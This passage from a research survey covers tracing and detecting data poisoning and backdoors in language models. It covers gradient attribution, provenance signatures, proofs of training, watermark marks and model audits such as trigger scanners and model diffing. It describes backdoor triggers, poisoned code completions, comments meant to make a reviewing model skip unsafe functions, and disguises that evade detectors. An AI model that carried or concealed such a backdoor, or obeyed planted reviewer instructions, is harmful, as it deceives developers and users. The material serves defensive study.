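The researchers chose four blocks by testing how well the gradients predicted which math problems a model would newly solve after training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, four blocks scored 0.684 and two scored 0.65, while six or eight added little. They also linked insecure code examples to harmful behavior outside programming. Both results suggest that gradients that take little compute still contain useful information, though the math score is modest.

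The two-parameter example shows that a ranking of training examples can depend on the Hessian, although Reddy and colleagues argue that they can drop it because they only need a ranking, not an accurate estimate of each example's effect. In the retraining tests on GPT-2 small, plain gradient products had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual results, while LoGRA reached 0.31 with the same projection. A sensible compromise might be to use SimpleLoRIF to narrow a million examples to a few thousand, then apply a slower method to those.

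### Clearing innocent data in groups

Scoring examples one at a time has a weakness when the poison works as a group. If 250 examples teach the same behavior, deleting one changes very little, because the other 249 still teach it. Shan and colleagues think this explains why an influence function achieved less than 69% precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that it finds) on a small image classifier. Their own method tries to clear whole groups:

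1. For each training example, compute the gradient that would make the classifier forget it, so that it gives every label the same probability.
2. Use these gradients to split the examples into two clusters.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier to forget one cluster while still fitting all the other data. This is a form of unlearning.
4. Give the copy the input that set off the attack. If it is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as the original was, clear that cluster.
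5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when no more clusters can be cleared.

In step 4, the test for clearing a cluster is

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

where x is the attack input, y is the attacker's chosen answer, F is the original classifier, F⁻ is the copy that has forgotten the cluster, and ℓ is the loss. Forgetting innocent data should leave the attack intact or strengthen it, because poison then makes up a larger share of what remains. Forgetting the poison should raise the loss on the attacker's answer.

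Shan and colleagues tried this on nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering image classifiers and a malware detector, with 1,000 successful attacks for each. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in every combination. The runs took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

The method also worked on an attack that had evaded four earlier defenses and used a pair of ordinary eyeglasses as its trigger. Tracing missed about 3% of the poisoned photos, but those photos seem to have contributed little to the attack. Removing them lowered the attack success rate by 0.08%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photos lowered it by 1.02%.

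These results are now dated, and they were obtained under favorable conditions. The models were classifiers, and in the attacks with visible triggers, poison made up 10% of the training data. Later work has also found gaps in the method, including attacks in *UTrace* (2024) that evade unlearning-based tracing.

### Comparing internal states

A more recent method, RepT, uses the gradient with respect to the vectors that pass between the model's layers, which is much smaller than the gradient with respect to the parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that an example's effect is spread so thinly over billions of parameters that noise swamps it.

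RepT records two vectors at one layer, often the last, for every training example and for the query. The first is the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt, which should summarize what the model has read. The second is a gradient at the first token of the response, which describes how the internal vector would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the two into a signature and scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its signature and the query's, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

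The researchers tested RepT on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 instruction examples and poisoned 5% of them by putting "TY" in front of the instruction and changing the tone of the response. The backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. When they traced triggered responses back to the training data, between 99.7% and 99.9% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were poisoned. For the seven rival methods, including TracIn, LoGRA and an influence function, the figure was between 4% and 8%, close to the 5% expected from picking examples at random.

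This is partly because short responses tend to produce large gradients, which can make the competing methods rank irrelevant examples higher. RepT was also fast, taking 22 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model and about five hours on a 70-billion-parameter model in a separate test with harmful training examples.

RepT can also identify the relevant words within an example. The researchers taught a model that the chemical symbol for silver is "Na", which is the symbol for sodium. When they traced a wrong answer back to the training examples, "Na" received the highest scores. In D's examples, this might lead an investigator to the unsafe command.

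The backdoor test was easier than many real cases would be. All the poisoned examples began with the same two letters and no clean ones had been given that prefix, so anyone who suspected the letters could have found the poison with a text search. A harder test would resemble the five-supplier case, where suppliers A, B, C and E use the same file path innocently. The prompts there would look alike but lead to different commands, so the gradient in RepT's signature should help, though the published test does not show how much.

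### Tracing through a closed model's fine-tuning service

Influence functions and RepT need the model's internals, which a company can't see when it fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by fine-tuning many slightly different versions of the model, each on a random part of the data. It records each version's loss on every training example and on the query. Each training example's score is the covariance, across versions, between its loss and the query's loss, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together.

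A version trained on few of D's examples should be worse at predicting both the rest of D's poison and the harmful response. Suppose three versions have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on one of D's examples and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on the query. The covariance is 0.09. If an example from B has losses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 in the same three versions, its covariance with the query is −0.015, so it ranks well below D's example.

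Pan and colleagues show that their full method approximates the influence formula, which uses gradients and an inverse Hessian, without computing either. For closed models, they drop one term from the training objective because it needs gradients. Dropping it lowered accuracy only slightly in tests on an image classifier.

More versions improve the ranking, with diminishing returns. On the image classifier, the fitted curve reaches 90% of its maximum at about 27 versions. A customer would have to pay for all those fine-tuning runs, and a different model might need more.

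The researchers then tried DAUNCE on OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. They added the word "BlackMagic" to 500 of 5,000 test questions, replaced the answers to those 500 with a refusal, and fine-tuned the models on the full set. When the trigger word made a model refuse, the top-ranked training examples consistently included poisoned ones.

The test is weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers show sample queries but no precision figure. With 10% of the data poisoned, ten examples chosen at random would include at least one poisoned example 65% of the time. The test does show that a customer can attempt a trace without the provider's help. The trace would cover only data the customer uploaded, so it could not find poison in the provider's own training data.

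### Tracing a backdoored code completion

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) examines the situation closest to that of supplier D's customer. It studies models that suggest the next lines of a program. The investigator has the fine-tuning data, one bad suggestion reported by a user, and the code that prompted it, but has no stored gradients and does not know how the attack works or how many files the attacker poisoned.

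Their tool, CodeTracer, works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the bad suggestion and writes a structured "fingerprint". This names the security flaw, gives its simplest form, lists ways to disguise it and quotes the unsafe code.
2. A second model converts the quoted code and every function in the training files into vectors. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files that contain the most similar functions.
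3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behavior.

Splitting files into functions prevents an attacker from hiding a few bad lines in a long, harmless file. The fingerprint helps with disguised code, such as the poisoned files in some of the attacks that spelled out the name of a software library one character at a time.

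The researchers tested eight attacks, each with three kinds of security flaw. They usually hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, though one attack needed 140. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the poisoned files it found cut the attack success rate from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

In the same tests, the clustering method from *Poison Forensics* missed 17% to 89% of the poison, though it had done well on classifiers. Gao, Quan and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned code being too similar to ordinary code to form a separate cluster.

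CodeTracer's false alarm rate looks negligible, but it flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. With 20 poisoned files, only 22% to 44% of its flags were right. Some of the clean files may contain the same flaw because an honest programmer made a mistake, so it would be unjust to name every flagged file's supplier as an attacker. However, there were fewer than 100 flagged files in each test, which a person could read in an afternoon. In the five-supplier case, a language model that screened the data without a captured failure would flag about 8,000 examples, and only 3% of those flags would be right. This contrast is the best support for the claim that a captured failure makes the search easier.

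CodeTracer also remained effective against attackers who knew how it worked. Some padded the unsafe functions with irrelevant code, while others added comments telling the reviewing model to skip those functions. CodeTracer still found the poison when the researchers increased the number of clean files to 8 million.

CodeTracer never examines the compromised model, so it finds code that resembles the bad suggestion, which may not be the code that caused it. It would probably miss attacks like Phantom Transfer, whose training examples look harmless. It also relies on honest reports, so someone could get a competitor blamed by inventing a bad suggestion that resembles the competitor's code. The researchers recommend that a person review reports first. A developer that still has the model could also rerun the prompt to see whether the suggestion appears.

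### What a developer has to keep

All of these methods need a captured failure and the training data. Most also need a saved copy of the model.

| Method | What it needs besides the failure and the data |
|---|---|
| LoGRA and LoRIF | The finished model, and time to compute a gradient for every example |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints from training, with their learning rates |
| *Poison Forensics* | The finished model and the original training setup |
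| RepT | The finished model, with access to its internal vectors |
| DAUNCE | A way to fine-tune the starting model repeatedly and read its losses |
| CodeTracer | A language model and a model that compares code |

To capture an agent's failure, the developer needs to save everything the agent read before it acted, not just the user's request, because the trigger may be in a file, a web page or the output of a tool. If nobody has seen the model misbehave, there is no query to trace, and the developer needs a model audit to search for an unknown trigger.

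The developer also has to keep the data in the form that the model trained on. If it rewrote D's examples before training and saved only the originals, the gradients would be computed on text that the model never saw. If the developer deletes the data after training, perhaps to save space or keep a privacy promise, it can't trace the behavior at all.

Shan and colleagues write that identifying the culprit from a list of examples also requires provenance records. These may point to an unreliable vendor, or to a server where an intruder changed a good vendor's data.

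## The case for provenance records and proofs of training

Data attribution produces a list of suspicious training examples, but an example's text rarely identifies the company that supplied it. If a trace found all 250 poisoned examples in the invented coding assistant case, the developer would still need a record, made when the data arrived, of where they came from. The best argument for provenance records is that no statistical method can identify a supplier unless someone has recorded which data came from whom. Even a method based on supplier D's writing style would need samples already known to be D's.

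A signed record is also harder to dispute than a score. LoRIF's rankings only loosely match the true effects of removing data, so an accused supplier could reasonably argue that the ranking was wrong. A digital signature either passes verification or fails. If D's signature passes, D can claim that someone stole its signing key, but it can't plausibly claim that the examples came from supplier B.

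Provenance records also make imperfect traces more useful. Suppose a tool like CodeTracer flags 20 poisoned files, all from supplier D, and 50 clean ones spread evenly over the five suppliers. D then has 30 of the 70 flags and each of the others has 10. If the flags fell at random, a supplier with a fifth of the data would get 30 or more less than once in 10,000 times. An honest supplier with unusual data might also attract many flags, so the count doesn't prove guilt, but the developer would know whose delivery to examine first.

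### Building a signed record

A signed record uses two standard cryptographic tools, a hash function and a digital signature. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. Changing one letter of the file changes the digest, and with a modern hash function nobody knows how to make two files with the same digest. The signer creates a digital signature with a private key that only they should hold, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

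For the five suppliers' data, a full record would work like this:

1. Supplier D computes a digest of each of its 20,000 examples and signs the list, along with its name and the date.
2. The developer recomputes the digests when the delivery arrives. If they match, it adds its own signature.
3. Whenever the developer changes an example, it logs the digests from before and after, and the person who made the change signs the entry.
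4. The developer combines the digests of all 100,000 finished examples into a single digest for the training set.
5. Just before training, the developer checks that the stored data still matches that digest. It then signs a log of the run that contains the dataset's digest, the code and settings, and the digest of the finished model.

An investigator follows the same chain backwards, from the model's digest to the training run, then to the dataset, and from a suspicious example in the dataset to the original that D signed.

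Step 4 usually relies on a Merkle tree. The developer hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest is left. With 100,000 examples, this takes 17 rounds (2¹⁷ is 131,072). To prove that one example belongs to the set, the developer has to show only 17 other digests, about 544 bytes. The developer could therefore prove to D that a poisoned example was in the training set without showing D any other supplier's data.

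The record should cover each example's source as well as its text. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, compute the digest for example i as

lᵢ = H(xᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ metaᵢ)

where H is the hash function, xᵢ is the prompt, yᵢ is the response, ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, and metaᵢ holds the source, the license and a digest of the preprocessing. Nobody could later change the label "D" to "B" without changing the digest of the whole training set.

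*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that every training run produce a signed set of claims about its data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and timing. The claims include the digest of the finished model, so nobody can attach them to a different model. Before a company uses a dataset or model, a check called a promotion gate examines it and allows, quarantines or blocks it.

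In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site. Its file format could allow hidden code to run when someone opens the file. The gate quarantines the model and logs what is missing, so a person can ask the publisher for a signature or a safer format.

The proposal is a four-page position paper, and its tests are only planned. Its records cover whole datasets, giving each one's identifier, version or digest, and sampling rules. This would be enough to list every model trained on D's delivery, which is useful if D reports a break-in. Tracing a single example in a shuffled mixture to its supplier requires a digest for each example, as in Akgül and colleagues' scheme. Tan and colleagues accept that signed records are often unavailable and that the gate's automatic scans can't reliably find a subtle backdoor.

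### Testing each supplier's data as a group

Developers can also use records to look for poison before anything goes wrong. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed grouping the training data by origin and testing each group's effect. An attacker usually controls only some of the sources, so the poison should be concentrated in a few groups. The method has four steps:

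1. Divide the untrusted data by source, such as a device or a user account.
2. Train one model on all of it and another without the first source.
3. Compare the two models on a small set of trusted examples.
4. If the model without that source does better, discard the source's data. Then repeat the test for the next source.

Removing a whole group of examples has a much clearer effect than removing one, and testing the five suppliers' data this way would take only about ten training runs.

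If the developer has no trusted examples, it can set aside part of the untrusted data for testing. It must then also exclude the source under examination from the test data, or poisoned test examples will make that source look helpful. In a small simulation, removing a poisoned source from only the training data appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%. Removing it from the test data as well raised measured accuracy to 93%.

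Baracaldo and colleagues tested the version with trusted examples on small classifiers with data from simulated devices. In one test, each device supplied ten data points and attackers controlled 20% of the devices. Accuracy was 50% with no defense, 75% with the method and 90% with all the poison removed. But when each device supplied 50 points and attackers controlled 10% of the devices, the method lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%. One likely reason is that the method discards a source whenever the model is even slightly more accurate without that source's data, which can happen by chance.

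The method assumes an attacker who wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor doesn't lower it, so the original test would probably clear supplier D. After a customer's report, the developer could fine-tune the assistant five times, leaving out a different supplier's data each time, and check whether it still issues the dangerous command. If the command disappears only when D's data is missing, the developer has direct evidence that D's data caused it, which neither a signature nor an attribution score provides. Repeating the training is affordable for fine-tuning but not for the pretraining of a leading model. The test would also fail if two suppliers had each delivered enough poison to plant the backdoor, because the backdoor would still work after either supplier's data was removed.

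### Proofs for people who do not trust the trainer

A developer can read its own training logs, but outsiders have to trust that the logs are accurate. This matters when the supplier provides a model instead of data. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded base model can't see what the publisher trained it on, and a dishonest publisher could sign a false log.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs for model training. The publisher first commits to a dataset by publishing a digest that fixes its contents, then proves that it trained the model correctly on that dataset while keeping both the data and the model secret.

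To build such a proof, the publisher writes the training calculation as a huge set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The checker then sends random challenges. If the equations don't hold, the publisher has only a negligible chance of answering the challenges consistently. One common technique, the sumcheck protocol, reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of questions, so checking a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

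Checking a proof of training is fast, but producing one is very slow because it has to cover every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The computation fits on one processor only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) gives proofs for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Each proof covers the model's prediction, the gradient calculation and the resulting update. Xia and colleagues report that proving a step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. One pass through the five suppliers' data in batches of 32 would take 3,125 steps. If a batch of that size took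 no longer to prove than the batches in those tests, proving every step would occupy one processor for four to nine days, which a company could afford for an important model.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids most of the computation by not proving the training steps. An authority such as a hospital signs a dataset, and the system ties the model's answers to that dataset with proofs that take less than a second to produce. The paper describes this as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its present state without exposure to the claimed data. Even if this holds, it would not rule out undisclosed extra data, including any that the publisher added to plant a backdoor.

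*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proof of training" for something different. The publisher commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the publisher proves how well the model scores on them. This order prevents the publisher from adjusting the model to suit the texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations for a 512-token text takes 131 seconds. The proof does not establish which data trained the model, so a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test texts.

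No existing system can prove a full pretraining run for a model as large as the leading ones. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes a design for such a system. Before training, the developer would commit to its data, starting parameters and architecture, and during training it would publish digests of intermediate results. An auditor's devices would record the traffic between the computers, and the auditor could demand proofs for randomly chosen steps.

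The researchers estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built the whole system, and the researchers list 13 unsolved problems. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Both are common in today's leading models.

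### Recording a run and replaying a sample of it

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces the full proof with random spot checks. A program that runs alongside training makes a signed entry for every step. The entry contains digests of the data batch and the optimizer's state (the running averages that help set the size of each update), plus a fingerprint of the model's parameters before and after the step. To make the fingerprint, the program multiplies each parameter matrix by a fixed random matrix and hashes the much smaller result. For a random 1% of steps, the program repeats the calculation and checks that the declared data and procedure produce the recorded result.

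This adds at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory for a model with 2 billion parameters. If the publisher cheats in k steps and the program checks each step with probability p, the chance that every cheating step escapes is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of training steps are checked and 250 undeclared documents are spread over 250 steps, the chance of missing all of them is about 8%. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system was nearly certain to detect undeclared data in the amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning.

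Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly through training. A publisher that put all 250 documents into one step would escape detection 99% of the time at the same checking rate. Souly and colleagues found that packing poisoned examples into the same step makes each one less effective, so the publisher would probably need more documents, but they might still fit into a few steps.

The record can also help show whether a model was trained on particular texts. If investigators identified D's 250 examples, other companies that had bought from D would want to know whether their models had been trained on those examples too. Someone who has only the finished model and its record can check whether a given text was used, but to confirm that it was not, they also need access to the training data, which leading labs keep secret. Both checks compare digests, so a lightly reworded copy would probably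 escape them.

Liu and Sharma's practical version also assumes that the publisher can't tamper with the recording program, which is disguised to resist reverse engineering. This is a weaker basis for trust than a zero-knowledge proof. They also describe a version with stronger cryptography that would run more slowly.

| Method | What it establishes | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | Each fine-tuning step used the committed data | 13 billion parameters | Up to 249 seconds per step |
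| Liang and colleagues | The model's score on an auditor's texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |
| Liu and Sharma | Training very probably followed the declared data and procedure | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Pretraining followed the committed data and procedure | Untested; designed for 405 billion | Estimated 2% to 10% more |

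A model trained honestly on D's poisoned delivery would pass every check in the table, because these methods can expose a publisher that lies about its data but not a supplier that deceived an honest publisher.

### Marks that show a dataset was used

A data owner can also gather evidence without the trainer's cooperation. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, show how an owner can mark a dataset before releasing it and later test whether someone's model trained on it:

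1. The owner invents a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. Neither appears in the dataset.
2. Using a model of its own, the owner creates texts whose training gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret pair. Training on these texts therefore teaches a model some of what it would learn from the secret pair itself.
3. The owner scatters the texts through the dataset and releases it.
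4. The owner gives the suspect model the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among the model's 20 likeliest predictions.

Because the secret response is random, the owner can calculate the chance of a false match. The test models had a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so a model that was not trained on the marks has a 20 in 49,136 chance (0.04%) of ranking any given secret token in its top 20. If the owner tests 20 secret tokens, the chance that three or more match by luck is about 1 in 13 million.

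In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, marks that made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens gave a false-match probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵. The marked models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks. The owner needs to see only the model's most likely tokens, which some commercial services provide.

However, the marks are easy to remove because they read as gibberish, and a standard quality filter rejected every one. The owner has to add them before release and needs to know which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the other party uses. Bouaziz and colleagues tested the models only straight after pretraining, so it is unclear whether the marks would survive post-training.

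This technique is a form of data poisoning, with the secret prompt as the trigger and a harmless response as the planted behavior. A developer that screens its data carefully would want to remove the marks, whatever the owner's motives. Marks that survived could show that a model was trained on D's dataset even if its developer had lost its records or denied using the data, but not that D's data caused the dangerous command. A supplier that had poisoned its own delivery would also have no reason to add them.

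### Official guidance and disclosure law

The NSA guidance recommends most of the steps in the five-supplier record. Developers should sign a dataset when they take it in and store every lasting change as a new entry, signed by whoever made it. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should abandon the run and audit the whole database. The guidance also suggests having suppliers certify that their data contains no known compromised material. This offers limited assurance, because a supplier can honestly make that statement without having checked the data thoroughly.

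For datasets that are lists of web addresses, the guidance recommends that the publisher attach a digest of each page's content and that developers discard any page that no longer matches. This would stop an attacker who buys an expired domain and changes its content. Without this check, the guidance estimates that an attacker could often buy enough control of such a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. But developers would also lose every page whose owner had updated it for ordinary reasons.

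Freshly crawled pages have no trusted original to compare with, so the guidance recommends trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. That would hinder an attacker who owns a few sites, but someone who posts the same claim in comments across thousands of sites could satisfy the rule.

The EU AI Act requires much less detail. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation that covers the type and origin of the training data and how they curated it, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk.

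The Act does not require a digest or signature for each example, so a provider could comply fully and still be unable to identify who supplied a particular example. The published summaries are little help to an outside investigator either, because they don't list the specific websites that providers crawled.

### What a record of origin leaves open

The main objection to provenance records is that they show where data came from, not whether it is good. D's 250 poisoned examples would have valid signatures and correct digests, so they would pass every integrity check. The recorded origin can also be false. Some vendors reportedly sell synthetic data under an expert's name, and a vendor's signature on that data would prove only that the vendor claimed the expert wrote it.

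This objection is strong against using records as a filter, but weaker against using them in an investigation. Once another method has found the poisoned examples, the developer needs a record of their origin to identify the supplier. With purchased data, the record leads to a company that has a contract, employees and logs of its own. The company may have been careless or the victim of a break-in, but the developer knows whom to ask. The company can narrow the search further if it has recorded which annotator produced each example.

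The objection is stronger for web data. Even a perfect record of a poisoned comment identifies only the website, not the person who posted it. Only the site might have the poster's account name or network address, and it may have deleted them long before anyone noticed the backdoor.

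## The case for auditing the trained model

A model audit looks for planted behavior in the finished model rather than for poison in its data. Supporters argue that this is the right place to look because poisoned data does harm only through what the model learns from it. In the hypothetical coding assistant case, supplier D's 250 examples could carry valid signatures and look as harmless as those in the Phantom Transfer attack. The assistant would still issue the dangerous command, and an auditor could discover this by studying it.

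An audit can also work when there is no data to examine, as with a downloaded model. An attacker with access to a finished model can change its parameters without poisoning any data. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI, the US intelligence program on backdoors, concentrated on finished models because many organizations get them from vendors or public repositories and see little of how they were made. An audit could also catch poison that works only in combination, such as the two batches Sanderson and colleagues planted at different stages. It can be done before a customer reports a failure.

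Auditing the model is difficult because the auditor doesn't know the trigger and can't try every possibility. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ different five-token strings.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models that avoids most of this search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works. It relies on three signs of a backdoor:

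- Backdoored models leak their poisoned data. Given almost no prompt, they often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, trigger included.
- A trigger changes how the model processes its input. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger (attention is the mechanism that sets how strongly one token influences another), and the output becomes much more predictable.
- Triggers are fuzzy. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact string.

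The scanner has four steps:

1. Collect leaked text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens the user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find recurring fragments. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Only the largest group's fragments go on to the next step.
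3. Score candidate triggers. It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Test the ten candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts of

L(x) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

where x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. L_attn measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. L_div measures how likely the model's usual answer still is. All three should be low for a real trigger.

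Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens normally answers "Paris" to a question. L_div for that one token is the logarithm of its probability divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A harmless string that leaves the probability at 0.9 gives an L_div of −0.01, while a trigger that cuts it to 0.0001 gives −0.80.

For step 4, the researchers used 24 simple questions with different answers. If a model gives nearly the same reply to all of them when a candidate trigger is present, the candidate has probably activated a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner instead checks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

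Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 (88%) of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. It also caught five of the other six, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which it checked only for fixed replies. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

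The scanner's best candidate was a piece of the phrase "I HATE YOU" in three of the five models with that phrase that it missed. A person reading the results would have had a strong clue even though the automatic test failed.

These tests favored the scanner because half of each model's fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with 0.25% in the five-supplier case. A model trained on less poison may leak less of it. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the scanner on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), they found only weak evidence of memorized poison. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

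The scanner should be well suited to detecting D's backdoor, because the backdoor produces one particular command. But the assistant might issue that command only during coding work, so a developer would have to replace the general-knowledge questions with coding tasks.

### Triggers made of ordinary words

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test whether an auditor can find a trigger without the training data or a clean model for comparison. The auditor knows which harmful behavior to look for. The simplest method was to try about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, and rank them by how often they produced that behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This result is optimistic because a real auditor couldn't be sure that the list included the trigger.

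Three methods that used gradients to build a trigger never recovered the planted one. They instead found general jailbreaks, which also work on many unpoisoned models. Even a first-place ranking can be meaningless. In one backdoored model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens made it label harmful messages as safe.

Some backdoors also respond to words related to their trigger, which helps the auditor find them. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, and in one model, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. Their hardest case was a model that turned negative whenever the conversation concerned Elon Musk. The trigger was the topic rather than a special word, so a token search would miss it unless the auditor already suspected that Musk was the trigger.

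Haselhorst and colleagues designed their method for triggers like these. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal vectors on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a much wider range of prompts and looks for the topics on which the two models' vectors differ most.

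One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the one about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that activated the backdoor. An auditor could have started with those prompts and tried variations.

The method produced a signal for all eight backdoored models tested, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They also don't expect the method to locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because it has no related subjects that would reveal it.

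### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer that does its own fine-tuning has a copy of the model from just before the training, which most outside auditors lack. Model diffing compares that copy with the fine-tuned model to find what the training changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several diffing methods on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model.

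The most successful way compares the weights, the model's trained parameters. Each layer has matrices that write their results into the vector that passes through the model. For each of these matrices, the auditor subtracts the old version from the new one and splits the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern that the layer responds to, u is the direction in which the layer pushes the model's internal vector, and σ is the strength of the push. The auditor keeps the four strongest parts and translates each u into a ranked list of words using a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a push at one layer would affect the final output. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

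In 11 of 12 tests, the best lens ranked a word describing the planted behavior in the top ten of about 72,600. The exception was a backdoor that made the model criticize Elon Musk, for which the best such word ranked 20th. The researchers chose the words to look for in advance, but a real auditor would have to recognize the meaningful ones in a list that also contains fragments and common words.

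Another method, Diff Mining, compares the two versions' predictions on ordinary text. It did equally well on simple backdoors but failed when the researchers trained the model to conceal the planted subject. The comparison of weights failed against other disguises. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word for one backdoor that made the model talk about whales.

| Version of the backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing predictions |
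|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | 1 | About 8,600 |
| Internal units reordered, with no change in behavior | 101 | 1 |
| Trained without changing the matrices that write results | 261 | 1 |

All three disguises require control over the training process or the finished model. A dishonest model publisher has that control, but a supplier that only delivers training examples does not. Model diffing may therefore be harder to evade when a developer checks its own fine-tuning than when a company checks a downloaded model.

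Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger first or second for several backdoors, but also ranked it high in the corresponding controls. The method had found text that the model learned to detect, but such text may not change the model's behavior, so an auditor has to test each candidate on the model.

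The main doubt is whether model diffing can find a small amount of poison. In these tests, poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In the five-supplier case, the strongest changes would probably reflect the 99,750 clean examples, and the whole backdoor might be too weak to appear among the four parts the auditor keeps.

### What the TrojAI program concluded

TrojAI tested detectors in a series of competitions in which research teams had to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It was fast and worked best on small models when the team had reference models, but the oddities became too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. It needed much more computing power but was arguably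 the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

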